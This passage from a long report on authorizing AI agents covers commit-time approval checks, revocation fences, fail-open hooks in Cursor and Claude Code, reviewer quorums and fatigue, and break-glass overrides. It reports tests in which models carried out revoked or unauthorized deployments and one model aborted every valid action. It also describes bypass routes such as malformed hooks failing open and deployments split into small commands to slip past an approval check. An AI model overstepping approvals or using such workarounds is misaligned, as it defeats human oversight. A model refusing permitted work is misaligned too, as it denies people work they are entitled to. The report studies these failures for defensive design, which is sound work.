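- the request to match exactly what the reviewer approved;
- the branch of work that sent the request to be still active.

A policy can omit the second, third or fifth condition where it doesn't apply. If one approval has lapsed, another that meets all the conditions is enough, much as an agent with several parents can keep its authority when one of them withdraws.

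Real failures show why the match must be exact. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the agent software OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor, for instance, showed a command without some of its arguments, and OpenClaw ran an approved command in a different directory. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after something had changed, as when OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten since the user approved it.

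Only one of the 17 advisories involved a permission that had since been tightened: OpenClaw ran a queued action after its operator had made the policy stricter. Jenkins, a tool for building software, provides a closer parallel to build 42. It let users rebuild a run whose script was no longer approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories are about OpenClaw, so they show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

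### How two true records can make a false approval

All the conditions must hold for the same approval. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket. A reviewer gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it.

| | Is the approval still live? | Was it given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
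| Approval 3 | Yes | No, for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes, for version 8 |

The agent now asks to change the ticket. A flawed check looks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It then looks for a record that matches version 8 and finds the one issued with approval 4. Both records are authentic and still true, so the check passes, although nobody currently approves a change to version 8.

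The two checks differ in the order of "every" and "some". Let J stand for an approval and s for a condition. The careless check requires that

for every s, some J satisfies s,

whereas commit-time authorization requires that

some J satisfies every s.

Enforcing the second rule requires each record to name its approval, and the service refuses to combine records that name different ones. Santos-Grueiro gives a machine-checked proof that any approval the service accepts is live at that moment and was given for the current version. The proof assumes that the approval service never reuses an identifier and always attaches the version that was current when the reviewer approved.

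None of the 17 advisories involved this kind of mixing, which appeared only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed. But replicas that merge by taking the union of their records store pieces of different approvals together, so a query that tests each condition separately could easily mix them.

Tying an approval to a version can also cause wrongful denials. In one test, all five models sent two changes to a ticket together, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the service refused the second. In another test, a policy that counted any change across the whole service refused all nine legitimate actions, while one that tracked only the relevant facts allowed them.

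### When approvals and actions live in different services

A single transaction can't normally cover two separate services, so a deployment service can't lock a record held by the approval service. Santos-Grueiro proposes a *reservation*, in which the approval service checks the approval and issues a single-use pass for one exact action. The deployment service uses up the pass as it makes the change.

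A reservation is a short lease, so like other leases, it can still be used after the engineer revokes the approval. If it lasts for τ and each service's clock may be wrong by up to ε, the agent can use it for up to τ + 2ε after issue. In one test, a reservation issued at tick 10 expired at tick 12. After a revocation at tick 11, the service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

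Shortening the reservation reduces that risk but makes the service refuse more legitimate work. When 16 workers changed different records on one cloud machine, 95.5% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit and 99.95% within a 300-millisecond limit. An engineer is unlikely to notice a 300-millisecond staleness window, so the longer limit seems better here.

On average, the software that selects a complete approval took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on the first check than a simpler program that also checks at the commit point. The whole sequence of check, reservation and change took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for a deployment.

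### What agents do when someone tells them

Agents could also stop by themselves if they knew about the revocation. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorized action when the service didn't check:

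| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.

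The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, because they often had no way to discover the change. They could have found 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools, but most models still went ahead in most of those cases. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in 12 and Qwen in none.

A notice worked much better, provided it arrived in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the final change along with its preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. In one common case, LangChain, another agent framework, shows the agent the current state, waits for a person's approval and then carries out the action without giving the model another turn to respond to a notice. When the facts changed during that wait, all 28 pending actions went through without authority.

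Warnings can also make agents too cautious. In a separate test, a model was given the result of a validity check and had to either commit or abort. GPT committed only 4 of 215 actions marked as invalid, but it aborted all 54 valid ones. Its stated reason was the need for another check, which the test didn't allow. Sonnet committed none of the invalid actions and 22 of the 54 valid ones. Relying on the model's judgment may therefore block valid actions as well as invalid ones.

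The clearest comparison comes from tests of OpenHands, a coding agent, running on GPT, Fable and Sonnet. With each model, the agent fixed bugs in a real software library and then tried to publish the result. After the agent had read its approval, the release service revoked that approval without telling it. The agent published to production in all 12 runs when the service checked only the state of the code, and in none when the service also checked the approval at the commit point.

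The zero follows directly from the rule the service enforced, so what the agents did next is more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, they published to a separately approved test environment, as their instructions allowed, and in the other they stopped. A refusal at the commit point didn't have to end the task, because the agents had an authorized alternative. The service also let through all 12 publications whose approval was still valid.

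Passing tests is weak evidence that an agent had permission to act. The code in all 12 unauthorized publications passed its tests. When Santos-Grueiro revoked approvals during three τ-bench tasks, the benchmark's scorer gave full marks to every unauthorized completion.

### Finding out whether anything is still running

A commit-time check decides whether one action can proceed when it arrives. After a security scare, the engineer also wants to know whether anything else the agent started could still take effect. Zhu and Wang show how she can be misled by reports that the agent's cancellation succeeded, its token was revoked and its process exited, even though another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent and a worker there can still act on it.

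They define *root-scoped quiescence* as the state in which nothing that depends on one withdrawn source of authority can produce a new effect. Other work can continue. Suppose the company withdraws the authority behind its release project:

1. A central ledger makes the *cut*. It retires the project's current authority, so nobody can delegate or extend it, and fixes the list of services and messages to account for.
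2. Each service installs a *fence*. From that point in its own log, it refuses any action that relies on the retired authority, and it signs a receipt for each relevant action it accepted earlier.
3. The services account for every message that was in transit. Each message must end up accepted, refused by a fence or expired.
4. Work with another valid source of authority can continue once the system has recorded the switch to that source.
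5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports into one result.

The cut alone doesn't stop a deployment already in a queue. If the ledger makes the cut at 10:07 and the deployment service installs its fence at 10:08, the service can still accept the deployment in between. The engineer can then see from the receipt that build 42 went out, which is more useful than a message that the cancellation succeeded.

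The third step is necessary because two services can each correctly report that they have nothing pending while a message is travelling between them. The verifier matches messages by identity instead of counting them, so a duplicate of one can't hide the loss of another.

The result is *quiescent* only if every service has a fence, every message has a known end and no relevant work remains open. It is *not quiescent* if there is evidence that something could still act, even when other evidence is missing. Otherwise, if evidence is missing or conflicting, the result is *indeterminate*.

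The verifier preserves conflicts when it merges reports. Each report has a key, and the verifier keeps one copy of identical reports. If two signed reports have the same key but different contents, it replaces both with a conflict marker. Suppose the deployment service signs one report that puts its fence at position 80 in its log and another, under the same key, that puts it at position 95. A last-writer-wins rule would keep one of them and might then report success. Here, further copies of either report can't remove the marker, so the company has to begin a new round of evidence under a new key.

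Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 prepared cases, using a ledger and a worker process on a single machine. In the central comparison, the worker had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the controller did | Cases | Did the late action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Cancelled it and made the cut | 1 | Yes |
| Cancelled it, made the cut and installed the fence | 2 | No, in both |

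The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded the old records before the cut. In two cases with missing evidence, the verifier returned "indeterminate". All 17 cases came out as the researchers had specified, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records they had falsified.

These tests show that the program follows its rules, but they involved no network or outside service. A real service would have to offer a fence and a full account of its pending work. If it offers neither, the result stays indeterminate, for the same reason that C couldn't answer during the partition. A permanent partition could also leave the engineer without a final answer, although fences already installed would keep working.

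### What no check can call back

None of these systems can undo an action after its commit point. Zhu and Wang's protocol records the action, and any repair is a separate task that needs its own permission. Some actions have more than one commit point. A card payment, for example, often starts with an authorization that sets money aside, and then a capture takes it. SoundGate can hold each step separately, but if a reviewer approves the first and rejects the second, the money stays set aside until somebody releases it. Khan suggests attaching the human decision to the step that nobody can reverse.

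Information is harder to recover than money. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored copy of a document can outlast the agent's permission to read the original. Checking permission when a change is committed may also be too late to protect the data in the request. If the agent sends customer records to an outside service, the service has those records even if it refuses the change. The company can prevent this only by checking the agent's permission before the request leaves the company.

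If an action such as a deployment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether it happened and may try again. SoundGate refuses the second attempt if it has the same key as the first, but this protection fails if the framework creates a new key for each attempt.

All three designs also depend on the company knowing every route by which an agent can act. Zhu and Wang's verifier returns "indeterminate" if a listed service can't supply evidence, but it can't detect a service that the company left off the list. It could therefore report "quiescent" while a forgotten script with its own password keeps deploying builds.

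## What should an agent do when a human approval is missing or disputed?

A service that checks permission at the commit point can find only an approval that somebody has recorded. An agent that asks to deploy build 42 may get no usable answer because the reviewer has gone home, the service that passes requests to reviewers is down, or the program that enforces their answers crashes. Two reviewers may also answer at the same moment, one approving and the other rejecting.

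| What goes wrong | If the system fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer answers | The action runs when the time limit passes | The request lapses and the agent has to ask again |
| The approval service is down | The action runs without a review | The action waits or fails until the service returns |
| The gate's own code raises an error | The action runs as though the gate had allowed it | The action fails as though the gate had refused it |
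| One reviewer approves while another rejects | The approval prevails | The rejection prevails, or the action waits until somebody settles the dispute |

### When nobody can answer

OpenClaw can ask its operators before it runs a command on their machines. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, it blocks the command if it needs to ask but can't reach any screen where someone could answer. Operators can change this setting to let commands on an approved list run anyway, or to let everything run. According to an older copy of the documentation, OpenClaw also treats a request as denied if nobody answers before the time limit.

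These defaults fail closed, but they matter only when OpenClaw would have asked for approval. According to one version of the documentation, OpenClaw runs commands without asking unless the operator tightens the settings. An operator who checked only the fallback setting could wrongly conclude that no command runs without a review.

A time limit also protects against late approval. If the agent asks on Friday evening and the reviewer clicks "approve" on Monday, the situation may have changed. OpenClaw reduces this risk by storing the exact command with the request and refusing to run anything different. That check wouldn't catch a security flaw discovered over the weekend, so the request should also expire.

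When a request ends without approval, the agent needs to know whether it was denied or timed out. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send risky actions to a second AI agent for review. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the first agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The distinction matters just as much with human reviewers. An agent can reasonably ask somebody else after a timeout, but asking around after a denial until somebody agrees would defeat the review.

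### When the gate itself breaks

Companies often connect an agent to their own approval system through a *hook*, a small program that the agent software runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call, and that can block the call. According to Cursor's *Hooks* documentation, the action goes ahead by default if the hook crashes, takes too long or returns a reply that Cursor can't read. Developers can have Cursor block the action instead by turning on the `failClosed` setting, which Cursor recommends for some security-critical hooks.

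Claude Code has a similar default. Anthropic's documentation from 2025 says that a hook blocks a call by ending with exit code 2, and that after any other error code "execution continues". Crosley, in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, stresses that this includes exit code 1, which programs usually use to report failure. A gate script that hits an ordinary error therefore doesn't block the call. An outage may also leave the call unblocked. Armadillo's *claude code hooks*, a set of unofficial notes, lists failed connections and timeouts among the errors that don't block a call when the hook contacts a web service.

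Anthropic explains in newer documentation that when a hook reports no decision, the call isn't automatically approved but still goes through Claude Code's ordinary permission rules, which may ask the user. This second check gives little protection to a company that has turned off the ordinary prompts because it relies on its own gate.

These defaults may exist because developers also use hooks to tidy code and collect usage statistics, and few would want a broken formatter to stop all work. But the same defaults also apply to a hook that guards production.

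Reports on Cursor's user forum show that a small error can defeat an approval check. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user had written a hook to block `git push`, a command that publishes code. The hook's refusal was malformed, so Cursor ran the command. The forum reply called this behavior, known as failing open, the wrong default for security hooks. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, an invisible character at the start of the input made a hook fail on Windows, and the script's own error handler then returned "allow". Setting `failClosed` can't prevent this, because Cursor receives a valid approval.

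The opposite error also happens. After an update, Cursor began treating an empty reply (`null`) from a hook as invalid and blocking the action. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a user whose hooks relied on that reply reported that the product was unusable.

Different versions of the same product can handle a request for human approval differently. The developer of agent-hooks-bridge, a tool for using the same hooks in several products, tested what Cursor does when a hook returns "ask". Early versions prompted the user. From version 2.4.21 Cursor silently refused the action, and in the version 3 releases it silently allowed it. The tool now converts "ask" into "deny", which is safer when nobody will see the question.

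Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes failures in her own systems. An audit of her approval queue found that scripts could skip waiting for human approval when certain components were missing. The system also built commands without validating them, so the command that ran might not match the one the reviewer had seen. A separate gate, which required proof of a bug before an agent could change any code, stopped enforcing that rule when a program it depended on was missing.

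*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the built-in controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols, using official documentation and released software. It reports that CrewAI runs a hook before each tool call but lets the call proceed after some hook errors. None of the seven places a gate at the service or device that carries out the action.

This evidence doesn't show how often gates fail. Jarmak says so about her own case, and forum posts come from people who have had a problem. The comparison by Zhan and colleagues mentions failing open for only one framework, but it doesn't record how the others handle errors, so they may fail open too. The documented defaults are the most widely applicable evidence, because they affect every Cursor or Claude Code user who hasn't changed or worked around them. The number of wrongful grants they cause depends on how often hooks break,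 which none of these sources measures.

A company can test its approval gate by breaking it on purpose. Jarmak recommends removing each component the gate depends on, in a contained environment, and then trying an approval, a rejection, a cancellation and a timeout. A rejected action must fail by every route, including routes that bypass the gate.

### How many reviewers have to agree?

Cursor and OpenClaw also document how they settle conflicts. When hooks disagree, Cursor follows the company's over the project's, and the project's over the user's. A company hook that allows an action can therefore override a project hook that refuses it. OpenClaw applies the stricter of two policy layers.

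These rules settle conflicts between programs or stored policies, not between two people answering the same request. OpenClaw sends each request to all connected operators, and a denial is final for that command. If the first answer closes the request, a hasty approval takes effect before a more careful operator can reject it.

Reviewers may often disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 agent actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45, so they disagreed on at least 42. Agreement among all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Turan chose mostly hard cases and used no human reviewers, so the rate of disagreement at a company could be quite different.

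An approval rule decides in advance how many answers are enough. A *veto* means that one rejection refuses the action however many people approve. With three reviewers, the common rules work like this:

| Rule | One approves, two are silent | One approves, one rejects, one is silent | Two approve, one rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two of three | Waiting | Waiting | Allowed |
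| Two of three, with a veto | Waiting | Refused | Refused |
| All three | Waiting | Refused | Refused |

When two of three reviewers must approve an action, and one approves while another rejects, the third decides. Adding a veto lets any reviewer stop the action, as requiring all three approvals would, but unlike that rule, it doesn't let one absent reviewer hold the action up.

Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous action, and their mistakes are independent. The action gets through 27.1% of the time if any one approval is enough, 2.8% if it needs two, and 0.1% if it needs all three. Now suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of being available and approving a safe action. Under the same three rules, the chances of approval are 99.9%, 97.2% and 72.9%. Requiring two of three approvals does well on both counts here. In practice, reviewers who read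 the same summary or trust each other's judgment tend to make the same mistakes, so extra approvals add less protection than these figures suggest.

Replicas can also disagree about how many approvals a deployment has. Mei, Omar and Lena review deployments under the two-of-three rule. Mei and Omar approve build 42 at 10:00, and both votes reach replicas A, B and C. At 10:05 Mei withdraws her vote through A. A sends the withdrawal to B, but a network partition has cut off C, so C still counts two approvals.

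| Replica | Approvals it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Omar | Waiting |
| C | Mei, Omar | Allowed |

C wrongly grants permission. As with an agent that has several parents, one spare approval would have made up for the missing withdrawal, but C can't know how many withdrawals it is missing. Spare approvals can't make up for a missing veto, because one missing veto always makes the "yes" wrong.

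If nobody could withdraw a vote or veto an action, C could answer safely by itself, because no later message could change the fact that two people had approved. However, the company could not then stop an approved deployment through the vote, and would need the engineer's separate right to stop it.

The replicas should store each reviewer's vote, not just a running total. If a network error makes Mei's software send her approval to both A and B, adding their totals could count her twice and let one person meet the two-person rule, whereas combining the named votes counts her once. Her software can also number each change she makes, so that every replica that receives both her approval and her withdrawal keeps the later one.

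### The objection from tired reviewers

The main objection to refusing by default is that it creates more approval requests. People ask for approval when the gate blocks their work, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests begin to approve them without reading them. The gate then still appears strict but lets through the action it was meant to block.

Turan models this with the same 125 actions, of which 83 count as dangerous because they needed approval or should never run. A guard gives each action a risk score and either allows it or sends it to a reviewer. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

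r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. Each further request costs two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard sent for review:

| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
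|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

So sending everything for review was worse than letting the guard allow roughly a third of the actions by itself.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With C = 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions, but at around 250 it matched the highest rate seen with the stricter guard.

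No human reviewers took part, and the simulated reviewer never rests. Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. With C = 25, the formula makes the reviewer miss 80% of dangerous actions from about the 65th request, so the reviewer inevitably does badly on a list of 125. The figures illustrate how fatigue could reverse the benefit of more oversight, but a company can't use 64% as a target.

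The guard in this model also can only allow an action or ask a person about it, so it can't refuse without asking. The result is therefore a stronger argument against sending everything to a person than against refusing, because a refusal takes up a reviewer's attention only if somebody still wants the action done.

### How to ask less without allowing more

The most direct answer is to sort actions by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that first refuses anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything known to be low-risk, and sends only the rest to a person. It classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The company might forbid its agent to delete the customer database, let it run tests freely, and require a reviewer for production deployments.

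Risk tiers work only as well as requests are sorted into them. On Turan's hard cases, a guard that missed no dangerous action also had to send practically every safe one for review. Tiers can handle the obvious requests, which are probably most of those in a normal day, but not the difficult ones.

OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with an AI reviewer than when a person approves each request. The AI reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees, so a person doing that job would find almost nothing to reject and could easily lose concentration. But OpenAI measured the approval rate on requests that its own staff had approved, and it used partly artificial scenarios to test for danger because its ordinary traffic contained too little of it. Adding an AI reviewer also adds another component that can fail.

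Narrower grants limit the harm a careless approval can do. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who overrides a denial approves only that exact action, for one retry in the same context, and the AI reviewer can still refuse it. Single-use approvals mean more requests, so a standing grant with tight limits is better for repetitive work. OpenClaw lets an operator permit one script with fixed arguments, so the agent can run it repeatedly without asking but must still ask before running any other.

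The company can also pause only the disputed action, so that waiting for an answer disrupts less work and reviewers feel less pressure to hurry. Zhan and colleagues tested a version of this for faults that spread between agents. In their smart-home test, one agent controlled a lamp and had read a corrupted schedule, while another controlled other devices correctly. Blocking the schedule at its source came too late, and 13 faulty lamp commands went through. Blocking every device command stopped the faulty ones but also the other agent's ten correct ones. Their system, Airlock, tracked which work had used the bad schedule, stopped all the faulty lamp commands and let all ten correct commands through.

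For build 42, the agent could keep fixing bugs while the reviewers argue, but the pause has to cover everything that depends on the deployment, including the email telling customers that it is live. Finding those dependencies requires complete, current records. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents at once, Airlock's central record fell behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided a faulty action after the alarm. Airlock kept its existing holds in place and never reported that it had contained the fault. If a company can't trace dependencies quickly enough, pausing the whole task would be safer.

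### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article also calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

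These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that deploys ordinary business software would probably fall outside both groups.

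Article 14 doesn't prescribe what should happen when an approval request times out. Its demand for a safe state is consistent with Massacci's point that stopping is safe only if the situation it leaves behind is safe. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, however, the article says nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so a missing second confirmation blocks action. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

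Requiring oversight doesn't ensure that anyone can provide it. Jarmak cites a 2022 study of 41 government policies on human oversight, in which Green concluded that people generally can't perform the role those policies give them. Jarmak recommends checking that a reviewer can see the relevant evidence, has time to judge it and can stop the action.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for the model instead of the gate. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft puts human control ahead of completing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must let a task fail if it can finish it only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027.

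An agent following that code would report that build 42 is waiting for approval and would not deploy it. It could still look for another way to make progress, as Codex often does after a refusal, if the alternative is separately permitted. For example, it could publish the build to a test environment that the company has already approved for that use. Splitting the deployment into smaller commands that each avoid the approval check would be a workaround, even if every command were on the approved list.

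## When does refusing cost more than allowing?

An agent that waits for approval does no harm as long as the company can manage without the deployment. When it can't, every hour of waiting does harm, which a universal fail-closed rule doesn't account for. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) makes this complaint about security systems in general: "rarely do they consider the risks of not granting access". *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Controls* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes too little access as, in effect, a denial of service to people trying to do their jobs. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) counts needless refusal by AI agents as a failure in its own right, called *overclosure*, such as when an agent asks a person about a trivial, reversible action that the policy already lets it take.

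In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) measured how much work a strict rule can block. Shaw tested a service that checks agents' tool calls and records each decision in a database before answering. If it can't complete the check or the record, it gives no decision. Shaw broke one component at a time for 20 seconds during 75-second runs at 30 requests a second. Under most faults, the service turned away a fifth to a quarter of all requests in a run, which was nearly everything that arrived during the fault.

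A slow database was almost as bad as one that was down. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, only 173 of 1,415 requests from agents set to fail closed got a decision. Heavy traffic can have the same effect, because each worker in the service accepts 64 requests at once and rejects any beyond that.

These tests ran on one laptop with deliberate faults, so they don't show how often a company would face such an outage. The service recovered within five seconds of each repair, and usually within one. An agent that could retry would have lost less than half a minute, a delay that would matter little for most work. The case against refusing is stronger when the outage is long or the work can't wait.

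### Allow, record, undo

Povey describes an employee who arrives early to print a project proposal and finds that somebody has changed the printer's settings. He could fix them, but he isn't authorized to, and he can't find the administrator. Under Povey's *optimistic security*, the system would allow and record his change, and the administrator could undo it later if it was unreasonable.

An optimistic system is more selective than one that fails open. Povey divides actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow, dangerous ones, which the rules forbid, and questionable ones, which may be reasonable but need rights the user doesn't normally have. An optimistic system still refuses dangerous actions. It allows a questionable action only if it has identified the user and has a *compensating transaction*, an action that returns the data to a valid state. It also keeps a log that users can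 add to but not alter, with enough detail to reverse what they did. Povey's prototype did this for changes to files on a Unix system. GUARDTs does something similar when it applies an edit and then removes it because a revocation has arrived.

Povey assumes that people mostly behave well and rarely need to do anything questionable, and that an administrator can repair the damage. He thinks the approach suits health care, where time is short, but not accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit.

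Agents fit these assumptions less well than employees do. An agent may be following an attacker's instructions, and at ten calls a second it could fill a log faster than anyone can review it. Povey's administrator can also warn or punish a user who abuses the system, but Bucci, Caballero and Karp point out in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that nobody can sanction an agent, only the person or institution behind it. Being able to undo an action therefore matters more when an agent takes it. Someone could remove build 42 from a test server, but could not take back an email to customers about it.

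Shaw's system offers a version without the undo step. When the database failed, agents set to fail open completed all 1,888 of their calls, and the software logged each of the 62 that ran without a decision. But when a different component failed, the records listed 65 calls both as having a decision and as running without one, because the agent's software had stopped waiting before the service finished.

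### Breaking the glass

Hospitals use a related method called *break-glass* access. A doctor who lacks permission to see a patient's record can override the refusal, usually by giving a reason, and the system logs the override for later review. Refusing access could lead to the patient's death, whereas the harm from wrongly granting it is usually a loss of privacy. But the system can't undo a privacy breach, so this method depends heavily on the review.

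At São João hospital in Porto, only a chosen group of staff can open genetic reports directly. Anyone else gets a warning about the law and has to give a reason to continue. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues examined the logs from May 2009 to December 2012 in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*. People outside the group made 5,608 attempts to open reports, 91% of the total. They continued past the warning in 55% of those attempts and gave up in the rest.

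The exception had become the usual way to get access. In 52% of the reasons that users wrote in their own words, they said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Many of these people probably should have had permission already. The attempts that ended at the warning are harder to interpret, because the log doesn't show whether the user was a curious employee who decided not to look or a doctor who went without useful information.

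Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, found a similar pattern in another hospital's logs. Staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was so large and the recorded reasons so uninformative that checking it for misuse was impractical.

Australia's national health record lets patients restrict who can see their information, and clinicians can override those restrictions when there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. ANAO, the national audit office, reported 205 overrides in March 2019, about 0.1% of all accesses. Only 8.2% involved a record with restrictions, so in the rest there was nothing to override. The agency running the system asked for an explanation each time, but some providers never replied.

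The override was still poorly supervised several years later. *Handling of personal information* (2024), by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, counted 6,557 overrides in 2022. The clinics and pharmacies the OAIC surveyed had all used the override that year, but 65% of those that answered the question said they hadn't. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. More than 63% gave no reason that met the emergency rule, but just 5% gave only unauthorized reasons. Many said the patient had consented, which can make the access lawful without making it an emergency. Clear misuse therefore looks uncommon, although organizations that don't know about their own overrides can't report misuse reliably.

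People can also get into the habit of using an override because it is convenient. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, describes nurses skipping the pharmacist's check by using the override in non-urgent cases, sometimes to avoid a queue.

An agent would have a similar incentive to declare an emergency whenever a refusal blocked its task. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) therefore denies agents break-glass access, which overrides the normal checks in an emergency. If the service that reports revocations becomes unreachable, a certified human operator can sign an emergency request. The broker, the program that carries out agents' changes, checks the signature against a separate emergency policy, and each override raises an alert and goes into a permanent log. The operator's authority could also be out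 of date, so emergency keys should be few and expire quickly.

### Comparing the two costs

Bucci and colleagues consider denial the right default, but accept failing open for emergency access, safety-critical systems, and cases where denial would do more harm than continuing. They say designers must explicitly justify each exception. A simple calculation can help designers do this.

Let p be the chance that somebody has revoked the grant, H the harm of a wrongful grant, and C the cost of a wrongful denial. (C is a cost here, not the machine.) If correct answers cost nothing, allowing the action has an expected cost of p × H, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The system should refuse when

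p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as p > C / (H + C).

The chance of a revocation grows with the time since the system last confirmed the grant. If revocations arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance that one has arrived after time t is

p = 1 − e^(−λt).

Putting this into the inequality gives the longest time for which the system should rely on the grant:

t = ln(1 + C/H) / λ.

Suppose λ is 0.001 per hour, or one revocation every six weeks on average, and C is 10. The units of C and H don't matter as long as they are the same. If H is 10,000, the limit is about one hour. If H is 100, it is about 95 hours. During the same outage, the system could therefore refuse a production deployment after an hour but let the agent keep updating a test server for days.

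C is the cost of this refusal, so it depends on how long the agent has to wait. If the agent can try again in a minute, C may be close to zero, and refusing is right even for fairly harmless actions. If the outage lasts all day, C rises and the limit gets longer.

### Where the calculation breaks

The formula assumes that losing contact is no more likely after a revocation than before one. An attacker can make that false, as with a browser that soft-fails. Suppose ordinary faults cut the deployment service off 1% of the time, but an attacker who has lost permission manages to cut it off half the time. Silence is then 50 times as likely after a revocation, so it multiplies the odds that the grant is gone by 50. The limit becomes ln(1 + C/(50H)) / λ:

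| Harm of a wrongful grant (H) | Limit with ordinary faults only | Limit with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 days | 20 hours |
| 100 | 95 hours | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 hour | 72 seconds |

These numbers are invented, like those above, but they illustrate how strongly the answer depends on who can cause the silence. Honest people can also create the link between silence and revocation, because engineers tend to revoke permissions and disconnect machines at the same time during a security scare.

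When errors happen together, they can also do more harm than the same errors would do separately. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), some cars froze and caused traffic jams, and Waymo promised to improve its software. One car waiting at a junction does little harm, so a value of C based on that car would badly underestimate the harm done by many cars waiting together. A company whose agents all depend on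 one permission service has the same problem, especially if one of those agents is supposed to repair the service.

If a wrongful grant could kill somebody or expose patients' records, there is no sensible way to price the harm. Any value of H is then arbitrary, yet it determines the answer. The formula also never forbids an old grant completely, and even with H at a million it would accept one for 36 seconds. A company can instead require a fresh check every time for some actions. But refusing can also kill somebody, and in those cases a fixed rule in favor of refusal is no safer than guessing H.

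### When stopping is dangerous

A *safe state* is one a system can stay in, without harm growing, until somebody decides what to do next. Refusing a new action usually leaves the system in its current state, but abandoning an action halfway can leave it in a state that nobody planned.

Suppose the agent is changing how the company's database stores customer addresses:

1. It blocks new orders so that the data can't change.
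2. It converts the addresses to the new format.
3. It switches the ordering software to that format.
4. It lets customers order again.

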